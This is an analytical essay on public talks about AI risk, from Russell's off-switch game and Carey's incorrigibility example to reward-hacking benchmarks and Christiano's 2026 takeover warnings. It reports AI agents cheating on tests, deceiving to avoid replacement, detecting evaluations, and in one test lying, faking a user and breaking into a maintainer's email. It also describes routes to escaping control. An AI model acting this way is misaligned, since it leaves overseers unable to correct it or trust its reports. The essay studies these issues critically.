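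Russell's favourite present-day example is social media. In his slides, the software's objective is to maximise clicks. The designers presumably hoped it would learn what people want, but it can also get more clicks by changing people to make them more predictable. Russell concluded that the better the AI, the worse the outcome. The mechanism is plausible, but his slides include no measurement of how much such software has changed anyone. The example also lacks the most frightening part of his argument, an AI that resists correction. If a company leaves a harmful recommendation system running, the more likely reason is that the system makes money.

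### Midas and the coffee robot

Russell began his 2017 TED talk, *3 principles for creating safer AI*, with Lee Sedol's defeat at Go, which had shown that AI was advancing faster than researchers expected. He predicted that machines would learn to read with understanding and would very soon afterwards have read everything people had ever written. With that knowledge, and the ability to look further ahead than people can, they would make better decisions than we do.

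Russell compared our position with that of the gorillas, whose ancestors gave rise to a more intelligent species a few million years ago. The only sure way to avoid the gorillas' fate would be to stop doing AI, and Russell, as an AI researcher, said "I'm not having that." His warning is more credible because he had no professional reason to invent a danger in his own subject. There is less reason to trust his hope that more research would remove the danger, since he had a professional interest in believing it.

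Russell explained the danger by quoting Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning that we had better be sure the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really desire. King Midas wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he starved because his food turned to gold, as did his relatives. Russell makes the same point in his slides with stories about genies, in which the third wish is to undo the first two.

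People can usually switch off a machine when they notice they have given it the wrong objective, but Russell's example of a coffee-fetching robot shows why that might fail. The robot realises that it would fail to fetch the coffee if someone switched it off, so it disables its own switch and perhaps tasers the other customers in Starbucks. Russell summarised this example of instrumental convergence as "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," and told the audience to remember that line if they remembered nothing else.

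Russell overstated the case when he said that this failure seems inevitable for any machine with a definite objective. For the failure to happen, the robot has to know that it has a switch, understand that people might use it, and be able to stop them. Its objective also has to leave out everything else, including the time and trouble of a fight in Starbucks. If nobody is likely to touch the switch in the next five minutes, the easiest plan is to fetch the coffee. The story is more worrying when a highly capable machine has a long task and people have reason to interfere.

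Russell's remedy consists of three principles:

1. The robot's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible.
2. The robot does not know what those preferences are.
3. It learns about them mainly by observing the choices people make.

Russell used "preferences" to mean whatever people would like their lives to be like, and he was not asking for saintly values. The robot places no value on its own survival. It expects people to switch it off only if it is doing something wrong, and it wants to avoid doing wrong even though it doesn't know exactly what that would be. It therefore lets them switch it off, and then learns something about their preferences.

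He spent much of the remaining time on what could go wrong with his own scheme. In one example, a digital assistant delays the UN secretary-general's plane so that its owner can get to an anniversary dinner. In another, a household robot tells its hungry owner to make his own dinner and leaves to help people in South Sudan, who need it more. A third robot finds nothing in the fridge for the children and cooks the cat, because it has not learned that the cat's sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. Russell found this last story reassuring, because a single such incident would destroy the domestic robot industry, which gives companies a strong incentive to get human values right long before machines become superintelligent. That incentive works for faults that customers notice and dislike. It is weaker for faults like the delayed plane, which harm other people but leave the customer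 satisfied.

### The Reith Lectures

Four years later, Russell made the same case in four lectures for the BBC. The Center for Human-Compatible AI said beforehand that he would argue that, on the current path, people would steadily lose control over AI while its effect on their lives grew.

The first lecture, *The Biggest Event in Human History*, was about the standard model. Russell defines people as intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. AI researchers applied this definition to machines, whose actions should achieve the machines' objectives. Russell would call machines beneficial to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. Because our objectives are inside us and no engineer has a complete copy of them, he says we have to build systems that "know they don't know the true objective", a line from the lectures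 quoted in HIFA's *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence*, a post on a health information forum.

This definition also avoids two of the disputes around Bostrom's talk. Russell said that it makes no sense to speak of a machine's IQ, so he does not need a single scale from mouse to Einstein. *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, a summary in a socialist magazine, reports that he also dismissed machine consciousness as irrelevant. It also reports that he hoped general-purpose AI could give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living, and that he thought it silly to blame corporations for maximising profit when we wrote the rules.

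The second lecture dealt with AI in warfare. In the third, *AI in the economy* (2021), Russell asked what people would do with themselves if machines did most of the work, and whether Keynes was right that we are born to strive. He also rejected the idea of an arms race for general-purpose AI. The BBC's *Nine Things You Should Know About AI* reports that he compared it to arguing over who has more digital copies of a newspaper, since one person's copy doesn't stop anyone else from having one. The comparison fits a finished program that everyone can run, but it works less well for a government whose rival has a better program or far more of the chips needed to run it.

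In the fourth lecture, *AI: A Future for Humans* (2021), Russell returned to his three principles and pointed to similar ideas in menus, market research and democracy. A restaurant prints a menu because the cook does not know what each customer wants, and governments hold elections for a similar reason. Russell said machines built on this model would be deferential, cautious and minimally invasive, and would let people switch them off. The examples make the idea seem more familiar than it did at TED. They also show its limits, because restaurants and governments ask people what they want but still serve their own interests too. Russell's machines are supposed to have no interests of their own, and the examples do not show how to build such a machine.

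### The off-switch game

Russell told the TED audience that, with suitable use of Greek symbols, researchers could prove that his kind of robot benefits people. The proof is in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-authored. The game has one robot, one human and one decision. The robot has an action in mind. It can act without consulting the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for the human, but it is unsure how good the action is.

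Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and -20 with probability 0.4. On average, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 20 = -2, while switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the human to decide, and the human knows which case is real, the human will allow a good action and stop a bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot does best to leave its off switch working, because the human's decision contains information the robot lacks.

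Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in general that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The gain is the smaller of the expected benefit of the good case (here 6) and the expected harm of the bad case (here 8). They note that the result closely parallels a standard theorem of decision theory, that free information never has a negative expected value.

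The link between the human's choice and the value of the action is essential. If lightning decided whether the robot went ahead, a strike would be just as likely for a good action as for a bad one. Waiting would then be worth -2 times the chance of being spared, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. A fallible human lies somewhere between lightning and a perfect judge. If the human makes the wrong decision at rate *e*, in good and bad cases alike, waiting is worth

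0.6 × 10 × (1 - *e*) - 0.4 × 20 × *e* = 6 - 14*e*

This stays above 0 as long as *e* is below about 0.43, so the human only needs to be a little better than a coin toss.

That result is less comforting than it looks, because the robot in the example is very unsure. The same sum gives quite different answers for more confident robots:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Best option without asking | Value of asking a perfect judge | Asking pays if the human's error rate is below |
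|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0 (switch off) | 6 | 43% |
| 0.9 | 7 (act) | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 (act) | 9.9 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 (act) | 10 | never |

A robot that is certain its action is worth +10 to the human gains nothing by asking a perfect judge first. If the judge can make mistakes, the robot expects to lose something by asking, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even though it aims to serve the human's interests.

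Sometimes that is what people would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car with a toddler on board, which should not offer its passenger a big red button. They also derived a formula for the incentive to wait, Δ, when the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] - |μ| × Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's willingness to allow an action rises with the action's value, which is roughly how good the human's judgment is. Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot defers when its uncertainty and the human's judgment together outweigh the loss it would expect if the human overruled it at random.

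In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more likely to wait but less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. Designers therefore can't solve the problem by making the robot as unsure as possible. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which reworks the model, describes the result as a fine balance. Because companies sell robots on their usefulness, they will be tempted to make them too confident rather than too unsure.

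Russell told his audience that they would be "provably better off" with such a machine than without it. That is true within the model, which assumes that the robot truthfully announces its plan, that the human can judge the plan and that waiting does no harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged that the model is also limited because the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what people want. With other sources, a robot might disable its switch, gather the information elsewhere and then decide for itself. A machine that has read everything people ever wrote would have many other sources. Russell called the theorem a first step, but "provably" is a strong word to use with an audience that can't see the assumptions.

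### Errors in the machine's own assumptions

After the talk, Chris Anderson asked what would stop a superintelligent robot from deciding that knowledge is better than ignorance and rewriting its goals. Russell replied that the robot would become more certain only as it became more correct. If so, the case in the bottom row of the table is harmless, because a robot that is certain is also right and does not need an off switch.

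*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) challenges this assumption. CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the wider theory from Russell's group in which a robot works out a person's goals from their behaviour. A system is "corrigible" if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. Carey constructed an example of a robot that is uncertain in just the way Russell recommends but is not corrigible.

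In his example, an action is worth either +2 or -50 to the human, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth +1. The human knows which case is real and can advise the robot. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers typed a plus sign instead of a minus in the robot's reward formula, which makes the robot value the -50 outcome at +54. This faulty robot doesn't know whether the action is worth +2 or +54, but it prefers either to the safe alternative, and nothing the human does can change its choice. The disaster happens 5 per cent of the time, an average loss of 2.5. People could gain at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 from all the other cases, so they would be better off without the robot. Letting the human order a shutdown doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey.

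Carey then tried several repairs. If programmers hard-code the robot to obey a shutdown order, people can ask for the safe alternative and shut down any robot that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. This works until the robot finds a way to bypass the point where the button operates. A large reward for shutting down makes faulty robots obedient, but it also makes sound robots shut themselves down. Finally, the programmers can promise the robot the same reward for shutting down as it would have received for continuing. This works if avoiding the button reduces the robot's reward even slightly, but fails if avoiding it brings a small gain.

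This is the most serious technical objection to Russell's scheme, because people most need an off switch when the programmers have made an unanticipated mistake. It does not show how likely such mistakes are. Carey chose the 10 per cent for illustration, and ordinary testing would catch many sign errors, though perhaps not before they did some damage. In 2019 OpenAI researchers reported that a language model had learned to write obscene text while they slept, because of a reversed sign. *The Off-Switch Game* left the problem of errors in the robot's model to future work.

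When Anderson asked why the robot could not be hard-coded to comply whenever any human tried to switch it off, Russell called this "a terrible idea" and gave the example of a five-year-old alone in a self-driving car. This is a good objection to a rule that covers any human, but a weak one to a rule that covers only a few authorised engineers, which is closer to what Carey had in mind. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that programmers could verify separately and that would still work if the rest of the system was badly wrong. His proposal is compatible with Russell's, and he thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within Russell's framework.

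### Learning from people who contradict themselves

Russell himself raised a difficulty with the third principle, which is that people behave badly, make mistakes and want incompatible things. He replied that a robot that learns from behaviour need not copy it. A robot that sees a passport official take bribes might understand that the official needs money for the children's school fees, and help with those instead. Lee Sedol played a move that lost the game, but a robot should not conclude that he wanted to lose. To infer what people want, the robot needs a model of how they think and where their thinking fails.

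That reply moves the problem to the model. On its own, the losing move could equally have come from a player who wanted to win and miscalculated or from one who wanted to lose and succeeded. We choose the first explanation because we know a good deal about Go players. A robot needs similar knowledge before it can learn anything from the move, and if that knowledge is wrong, more observation may only make it more confident in the wrong answer. This is Carey's objection in a more ordinary setting.

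Even a perfectly rational person's goals can be hard to infer from their actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) analyses cases in which the best action for one goal is also a best action for another. Suppose one kind of person wants only coffee, another is equally happy with coffee or tea, and a robot initially thinks the two equally likely. A coffee lover always takes coffee and an indifferent person takes it half the time, so seeing someone take coffee raises the robot's confidence that the person is a coffee lover from one half to only two thirds. Repeated observation would help here, but not if both goals always called for the same behaviour. People can convey their goals better by choosing actions partly to teach the robot, provided that it interprets them that way. This requires more effort from the human than Russell's picture of a machine that learns by watching.

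Russell thought the hardest part was dealing with many people, because a machine has to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Data on what people want cannot settle how much each person's wants should count, and he said that economists, sociologists and moral philosophers would have to help. In the abstract for a 2025 Oxford lecture, Russell (2025) called assistance games, his general name for this kind of model, an approach that "seems promising" but still has a number of open questions.

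### The distance from language models

Meanwhile, the industry built its most capable systems differently. Developers first train a language model to predict text. They then train it to favour answers that people or other models rate highly, and reward it for completing tasks such as writing code that passes a test. Each stage maximises a score fixed in advance, as in the standard model. The finished system may say that it is unsure what a user wants and ask a question. This behaviour is useful, but the system learned it in training, and the off-switch theorem does not guarantee that it will persist when the stakes are high.

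Russell has suggested that these methods will run into limits. According to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of the Ethics in AI Colloquium*, he told an Oxford audience that existing transformers, the networks behind language models, cannot spend longer on a hard question than an easy one. He added that little high-quality text is left to train them on. Developers now sell models that reason at length about hard questions, so the first limit no longer applies. Anyone who wants to use assistance games in practice will probably have to adapt them to language models instead of waiting for a technology that replaces those models.

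Russell predicted in 2017 that machines would have plenty of evidence about human values, because most writing is about people doing things and other people getting upset about it. He gave this as a reason for optimism, and the prediction has held up very well. Language models have now been trained on much of that writing, and any good one can correctly answer whether a family wants to eat its cat. Midas stories in which a machine simply misunderstands what people want are therefore out of date, as is Bostrom's smile example.

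### Whether Midas fits the systems of 2026

A machine can also understand the wish and satisfy something else. Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI agent cheats to pass an automated check instead of doing the work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents do this on ordinary tasks. The company ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent.

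The full range is much wider. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports rates of 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The individual figures are rough. The true rate for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1 per cent, could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers. Neither the uncertainty in the figures nor Gray Swan's business with developers could explain a gap between 1 and 60 per cent.

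One of the test cases matches the King Midas story almost exactly. Someone asked an agent to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. It followed the request as written but ignored something the request left out, which any colleague would have known to check.

The Midas comparison fits other cases less well. Britain's AI Security Institute counts it as cheating when a model goes outside the scope of a test or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in the institute's 2026 cyber tests did so, and that when asked afterwards they called it wrong less than half the time. Midas could have avoided his fate by wording his wish more carefully, but these models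 were given careful wording and went against it.

Russell's argument can still explain such cases if the wrong objective lies in the training rather than in the user's request. A developer who rewards a model for passing tests wants working code, but also ends up rewarding any trick that passes them. The model may then carry the habit into new tasks, whatever its instructions. This explanation also fits the large differences between models on the same 25 scenarios, since the models were trained differently. The best models' low cheating scores support Russell's view that this is an engineering problem. They don't show that any developer has adopted his three principles, and the test measured cheating rather than whether an agent would let someone switch it off.

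A different set of experiments comes closer to his third principle, that a machine should learn from correction. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When agents were told that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent also cheated.

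Vaid also changed only the label on the cheat, from accepted to rejected. In Russell's theory, a rejection is evidence about what people want, and an agent that sees one should stop. Most of Vaid's agents copied the rejected cheat. In a version where an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent of agents still cheated. They might have given more weight to a human reviewer, but they had the information that Russell's robot would have used.

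## Talks by deep-learning pioneers, laboratory researchers and others from 2018 onward

Of the three speakers who had warned TED audiences by 2017, only Russell did AI research, and he had not built the neural networks that were then transforming the field. Later speakers had worked much more closely with that technology. In 2023 they included Ilya Sutskever, chief scientist of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared computing's highest honour, the Turing Award, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Bengio spoke at TED in 2025. Paul Christiano, who developed a standard method of training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, spoke in November 2026.

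### Tegmark's rocket and his proofs

When Max Tegmark spoke at TED in April 2018, he had already moved his research at MIT from physics to machine learning. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Max Tegmark*, he recalls that his colleagues were polite but wondered if he had lost his mind.

In *How to get empowered, not overpowered, by AI*, for which Amara has full subtitles, Tegmark compared AI to a rocket, which needs power, steering and a destination. He illustrated AI's growing power with a landscape of tasks, in which height stands for how hard a task is for AI and sea level stands for what AI can already do. The water rises as AI improves. This picture represents uneven abilities better than Bostrom's line from mouse to Witten, since it can show a machine that is good at chess but not at housework. But we learn how hard most tasks are for AI only when AI can do them, so the picture is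 little use for forecasting.

Tegmark's main point was about how to steer AI. He said that people invented fire, "screwed up a bunch of times" and then invented the fire extinguisher. He called learning from mistakes a lousy strategy for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every task, because we might get only one attempt. To those who accused him of scaremongering, he replied that MIT calls thinking through the risks safety engineering, and that NASA thought through everything that could go wrong before Apollo 11.

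NASA also learned from its mistakes. After a fire during a ground test killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, engineers redesigned the spacecraft and flew it without a crew before putting astronauts aboard. Apollo is a good argument for planning ahead, but its planners relied on learning from failures that the programme could survive. The later speakers disagree about whether AI will also produce survivable failures that serve as warnings.

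Tegmark also divided alignment into three parts: getting machines to understand our goals, adopt them and retain them. Language models have since made a lot of progress on the first part.

Max Tegmark returned to TED in 2023. According to Video Highlight's *How to Keep AI Under Control*, a summary of the talk, he said that things had gone even worse than he had predicted. This time he offered a technical proposal, which Mayer (2023) outlines in *Thoughts on Max Tegmark's AI verification*. A person specifies what a tool should do, and a powerful AI builds the tool and supplies a proof that it meets the specification. Finding the proof may take superhuman ability, but a short, simple program can check it, so people need to trust only the checker.

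Proving anything about a large neural network is very hard, so Tegmark proposes using networks to discover an algorithm and then having another AI rewrite it as ordinary code. In his demonstration, a network learned to add from examples, an AI tool turned what the network had learned into a Python program, and verification software proved that the program adds any numbers correctly.

Addition can be specified in one line, but nobody has a specification for "does not harm people", so Tegmark's proposal faces the problem of King Midas again for anything much more ambitious than addition. Mayer raises another difficulty. Even if the software proves that a program will switch itself off within a day, the program might keep running by exploiting a bug in the operating system, which the proof did not cover, and rewriting itself, and a superintelligence would be good at finding such gaps.

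Tegmark (2023), in *Provably Safe AI*, wants proofs strong enough to make the harm impossible according to the laws of physics. Tegmark and Omohundro, in *Provably safe systems*, call this the only path that guarantees safe, controlled AGI. If only a proof counts as a guarantee, that claim is nearly true by definition, and it leaves open whether such proofs are achievable. The method looks more promising for ordinary software. In a later talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described applying it to the messaging app Signal. Verified software would prevent an AI from escaping its sealed environment through a bug, one of the routes Bostrom describes, but not from persuading an employee to help it.

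### Yudkowsky and the first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a six-minute TED talk without slides in April 2023. He said he had more or less founded the field of alignment and considered himself to have failed. According to *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, he argued that engineers adjust enormous tables of numbers until the system works, without understanding why it works. He guessed that something smarter than humanity was at most two breakthroughs away, each as big as the transformer. He said that rewarding such a system with a thumbs up would not make it want good things once it was smarter than its trainers, and that nobody could learn from the first serious failure because it would kill everyone.

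Tegmark had made a milder point about having only one attempt. Developers get many attempts with weaker systems, but Yudkowsky holds that the lessons will not apply to an AI smart enough to be truly dangerous, because it will be meaningfully different from its predecessors. His argument has some force, since a system with no chance of taking over will not try, and its good behaviour is therefore poor evidence about a system that does have the chance.

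It still doesn't justify Yudkowsky's near certainty of disaster. If five independent safeguards each have an even chance of working, the chance of disaster is about 3 per cent (1/2⁵) when any one of them is enough to prevent it, but about 97 per cent when all five have to work. Yudkowsky treats safety much more like the second case, and his six-minute talk was too short to show that he is right. He told the audience this and referred them to a longer list of reasons he had written.

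He compared humanity to an amateur playing chess against Stockfish, a leading chess program. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even without being able to predict its moves. But that prediction assumes an even start. A grandmaster with an extra queen would beat Stockfish, and people start with nearly all the pieces, since they own the power stations, factories and armies. The comparison becomes more worrying as companies give AI systems more to control.

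Yudkowsky proposed an international ban on large training runs. Governments would track every sale of the necessary chips, and would risk a shooting conflict to destroy an unmonitored data centre in a country that had not signed. He did not expect this to happen. He added that he had heard people outside the technology industry were understanding his point faster than people inside it.

### Hinton on brains and digital copies

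The following month Hinton, who had just left Google, gave a lecture at Cambridge called *Two Paths to Intelligence*. It offered something the earlier talks lacked, a reason from the mechanics of learning to expect digital systems to overtake people. He had come to this view only recently. The argument goes like this:

1. What a neural network knows is stored in its weights, which are numbers that set the strength of its connections. Any suitable computer can hold the same numbers, so thousands of machines can run exact copies of one network.
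2. Each copy studies different data and works out how its own weights should change.
3. The copies average these changes and all of them adopt the result. Each has then learned from everything that any of them saw.
4. Brains cannot do this. No two are wired alike, so one person's connection strengths would be useless in another person's head.
5. People therefore have to put what they know into words, and the listener's brain has to adjust until it could have produced the same words.

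Therefore digital systems can pool what they learn far faster than people can.

The third step is exact. If *N* copies start with the same weights *w*, and copy *i* calculates a correction *gᵢ* from its share of the data, the new weights are

*w* + (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + ... + *g_N*) / *N*

If the copies have equal shares of the data, the result is the same as if one machine had gone through all the data before making a single correction. If one copy's data would raise a weight by 0.4 and another's would lower it by 0.1, both copies raise it by the average, 0.15. Developers train large models this way every day.

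Hinton estimated that a sentence carries about a hundred bits, whereas copies of a large model can exchange trillions. Linguists estimate that speech carries about 39 bits a second. At that rate, it would take some 13,000 years to read aloud the weights of a model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each. This comparison exaggerates the model's advantage, because most of those bits are redundant. Engineers have compressed the corrections that copies exchange several hundredfold with little loss, which would reduce the 13,000 years to a few decades.

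Hinton also noted that brains use far less power. A brain runs on about 30 watts, partly because it doesn't need to behave exactly like any other brain. This also means that its knowledge dies with it, and Hinton called this way of computing "mortal".

Hinton relied on instrumental convergence to argue that capable AI systems could be dangerous, since he expected people to let them set their own sub-goals. He added that such systems will have learned how to manipulate people from everything people have written about manipulation.

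### Doubts about the comparison

Weight sharing works only among copies of a model that stay the same. Two companies' models cannot average their weights any more than two brains can, and copies of one model that train separately for too long usually can't either. Weight sharing also happens mainly during training. In 2023, millions of people a day used ChatGPT, but its weights were fixed, so no copy learned from the others' conversations unless OpenAI later trained a new version on them.

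Digital systems learn less from each page than people do, so part of the advantage of having thousands of copies goes into making up for that. A child has heard perhaps a hundred million words by adolescence, while a large language model trains on trillions.

Hinton's most striking evidence was that GPT-4, with perhaps a trillion connections, knew far more than any person, whose brain has about a hundred trillion. He suggested that the machine's learning algorithm might therefore be better than the brain's. But the two face different problems, as Hinton has often pointed out himself. A person lives for about two billion seconds, so a brain has some 50,000 connections for each second of experience and has to learn as much as possible from little experience. A language model has to fit a huge amount of text into relatively few connections. The model therefore does better when they are compared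 by facts per connection, but the person would do better by facts per page read.

It would be fairer to compare thousands of copies with a whole society, which pools knowledge through books, schools and specialists. People also make different mistakes and can correct one another, whereas identical copies share the same blind spots.

These objections limit the argument but don't defeat it. A developer who updates one model for all its users can do something close to giving every surgeon the experience of all the others by the next morning, which a society can't do. The argument also partly resolves the doubt about whether Harris's million parallel copies could build on each other's results, since they can do so to some extent by averaging their weights.

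Hinton was less certain than Yudkowsky and proposed less. He said in 2023 that AI risk, unlike climate change, had no obvious remedy, and he mainly wanted more researchers to work on it. Two years later, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within twenty years at 20 per cent. He still disagreed with LeCun, who had equally good credentials and was more optimistic.

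### Sutskever's forecast of cooperation

Sutskever spent most of *The Exciting, Perilous Journey Toward AGI* on the benefits of AI. In his main example, a digital doctor would make today's healthcare look like sixteenth-century dentistry. He then said that a very powerful AGI could improve itself and might "want to go rogue". The warning was mild, but he was chief scientist of a company trying to build AGI, and he said he was himself working on preventing AGI from going rogue.

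Sutskever's new argument concerned the risk that other laboratories might take no precautions even if OpenAI took every one. He predicted that as AI improved, everyone would see how dramatic AGI was going to be, and that competitors would then cooperate on safety out of self-interest. He cited the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers had just set up, and OpenAI's promise to help, instead of compete with, another company that was far ahead and close to AGI.

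Suppose that racing ahead would bring a company a gain *G* and raise the probability of a disaster by *r*, and that the disaster would cause the company a loss *L*. Self-interest then favors holding back only if the expected loss, *r* × *L*, is greater than *G*. Sutskever expected more capable AI to make people take the expected loss seriously. But more capable AI also increases *G*, because winning the race becomes more valuable. And if a company believes that its rivals will race anyway, it will treat *r* as close to zero, because its own restraint would hardly change the probability of disaster, and it will race too.

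Three years later Christiano described the industry similarly. In *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, Gibbs (2026) reports him saying that an attitude of "if I don't do this, someone else will" kept companies going even when they recognised problems. OpenAI's promise does little to relieve the pressure to race, because it applies when one company is far ahead, and the pressure is greatest when several are close.

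### Other dangers at TED in 2023

Yejin Choi, then at the University of Washington, was one of several AI researchers who gave TED talks that year on different problems. She called AI "incredibly smart and shockingly stupid". When she told GPT-4 that five shirts took five hours to dry in the sun and asked how long thirty would take, it answered thirty hours. Choi thought that machines lacked common sense and that making them bigger would not fix this. She also worried that only a few companies could afford to build the largest models and that outside researchers could not inspect them.

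Choi's examples are out of date, because current models answer such questions easily. Her view of the danger was closer to Bostrom's than her talk's title suggests. She retold his story of a machine that kills everyone to make more paper clips, and argued that adding a rule against killing people wouldn't help, because the machine might kill all the trees instead. Her solution was to teach machines the norms that people take for granted.

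Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, was most concerned about false information. For example, a chatbot had accused a real professor of sexual harassment and cited a newspaper article that didn't exist. Marcus wanted systems that combine neural networks with explicit rules and facts. He also wanted a neutral international agency for AI, which would have been useful against loss of control as well.

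Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was the most direct. In her talk that autumn, she called existential risk a distraction from harms already happening, such as the energy that models use, biased images and the use of artists' work without their consent. She showed tools for each of these. Her talk gave machine learning researchers more to measure than Yudkowsky's or Sutskever's did. That is a good reason to work on present harms, but it doesn't make future harms any more or less likely.

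### Bengio's machine without goals

By the time Bengio spoke at TED in April 2025, companies were selling AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, and the length of the tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. He argued that agency was the dangerous part, because a system that can plan and has a goal may deceive people to achieve it. He described experiments in which AI models had deceived people to avoid being replaced.

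Bengio's alternative, which he calls Scientist AI, would try to understand the world without trying to change it. It resembles the harmless, reference-book superintelligence that Nicholas Carr allows for in his objection to Bostrom. One part of the system would generate theories that could explain the data. Another would answer questions using all the plausible theories, weighting each by how well the evidence supports it. Bengio hoped the system would speed up scientific research and act as a guardrail by estimating whether another system's proposed action was likely to do harm.

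Suppose an agent wants to change the settings of a power grid. A theory with 95 per cent of the weight puts the chance of serious harm at 0.1 per cent, and a rival theory with the other 5 per cent puts it at 60 per cent. The guardrail's estimate is

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.6 ≈ 0.031

or about 3 per cent. If the limit is 1 per cent, the guardrail blocks the action, although the leading theory would have allowed it. This is Russell's idea of a machine that stays unsure, applied to facts about the world as well as to human preferences. It inherits Carey's objection too, because if every theory on the list overlooks the danger, averaging them doesn't help.

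Bengio's design also requires someone to define harm. A few lines of code could turn a very good predictor into an agent, since a program can query it for the action that would earn the most money and then take that action. The design might give a careful company a safer system, but other companies could remove the safeguard. Bengio has not claimed that it is a complete solution. He told Wiblin that even a 1 per cent chance of something going really badly was unacceptable to him, and that the stakes justified trying several approaches.

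### Christiano in Toronto

The most recent of these warnings came at the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto that Hinton helped to create. AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* (2026) lists him on the nominating committee, with a co-founder of Google DeepMind and the head of METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. An invitation from this committee is better evidence of expertise in AI than one from TED's curators, but its members are hardly neutral about whether AI risk matters.

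Hinton introduced the first lecture, on 9 November. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he said that he and his peers had always assumed it would be good for neural networks to become more intelligent than people. He also said that nature has few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one. He had told Khatchadourian almost the same thing in 2015.

Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He later worked on AI safety for the US government. According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, he began with what he called his most important sentence, that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. By a takeover he meant AI systems pursuing their own goals, with people about as able to stop them as one person is to stop the US military. He put the chance at "something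 like a coin flip" if companies developed AI as fast as they could.

He began with a fault in his own training method, which rewards a model for a high score. Models were learning to get that score without helping people. He described a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which an agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. When a human maintainer got in the way, the agent lied, created a fake user to back up the lie and broke into the maintainer's email. This closely resembles Russell's coffee robot. However, the agent was pursuing a narrow task that people had set rather than seeking power for its own sake.

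The second lecture was about the speed of AI progress. Nichols (2026), in *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*, reports Christiano's view that AI had achieved more in mathematics in October 2026 than in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if machine learning research went the same way, with AI systems designing their successors. Owain Evans, who gave the 2025 lectures, traces the earlier progress in the slides for *Lecture 3*, from two-digit addition in 2019 to olympiad problems in 2025. Christiano conceded that machine learning is messier than mathematics and depends more on computing power. A computer can check a proof at once, but finding out whether a new model is better requires training it, which takes time and many chips. But he noted that companies are putting much more money and effort into automating AI research.

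In the third lecture he answered the objection that developers would notice trouble in testing and slow down. He said models can detect tests and adjust their behaviour. He also doubted that anyone could slow down in time if AI went from moderate effects to superhuman ability within months. He therefore wanted AI development to slow at once, until companies and governments had the means to slow it later. In practice this meant "not training GPT-7" rather than giving up AI.

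A week later Christiano, speaking as a private citizen and not for OpenAI, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel some shorter-term figures. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he thought the risk for the coming year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, adds that he saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and thought no single current approach had better than even odds of controlling it. He wanted laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which might take six to twelve months. Otherwise a rival could steal the work and race ahead just when its owners needed to slow down. He admitted that few people agreed.

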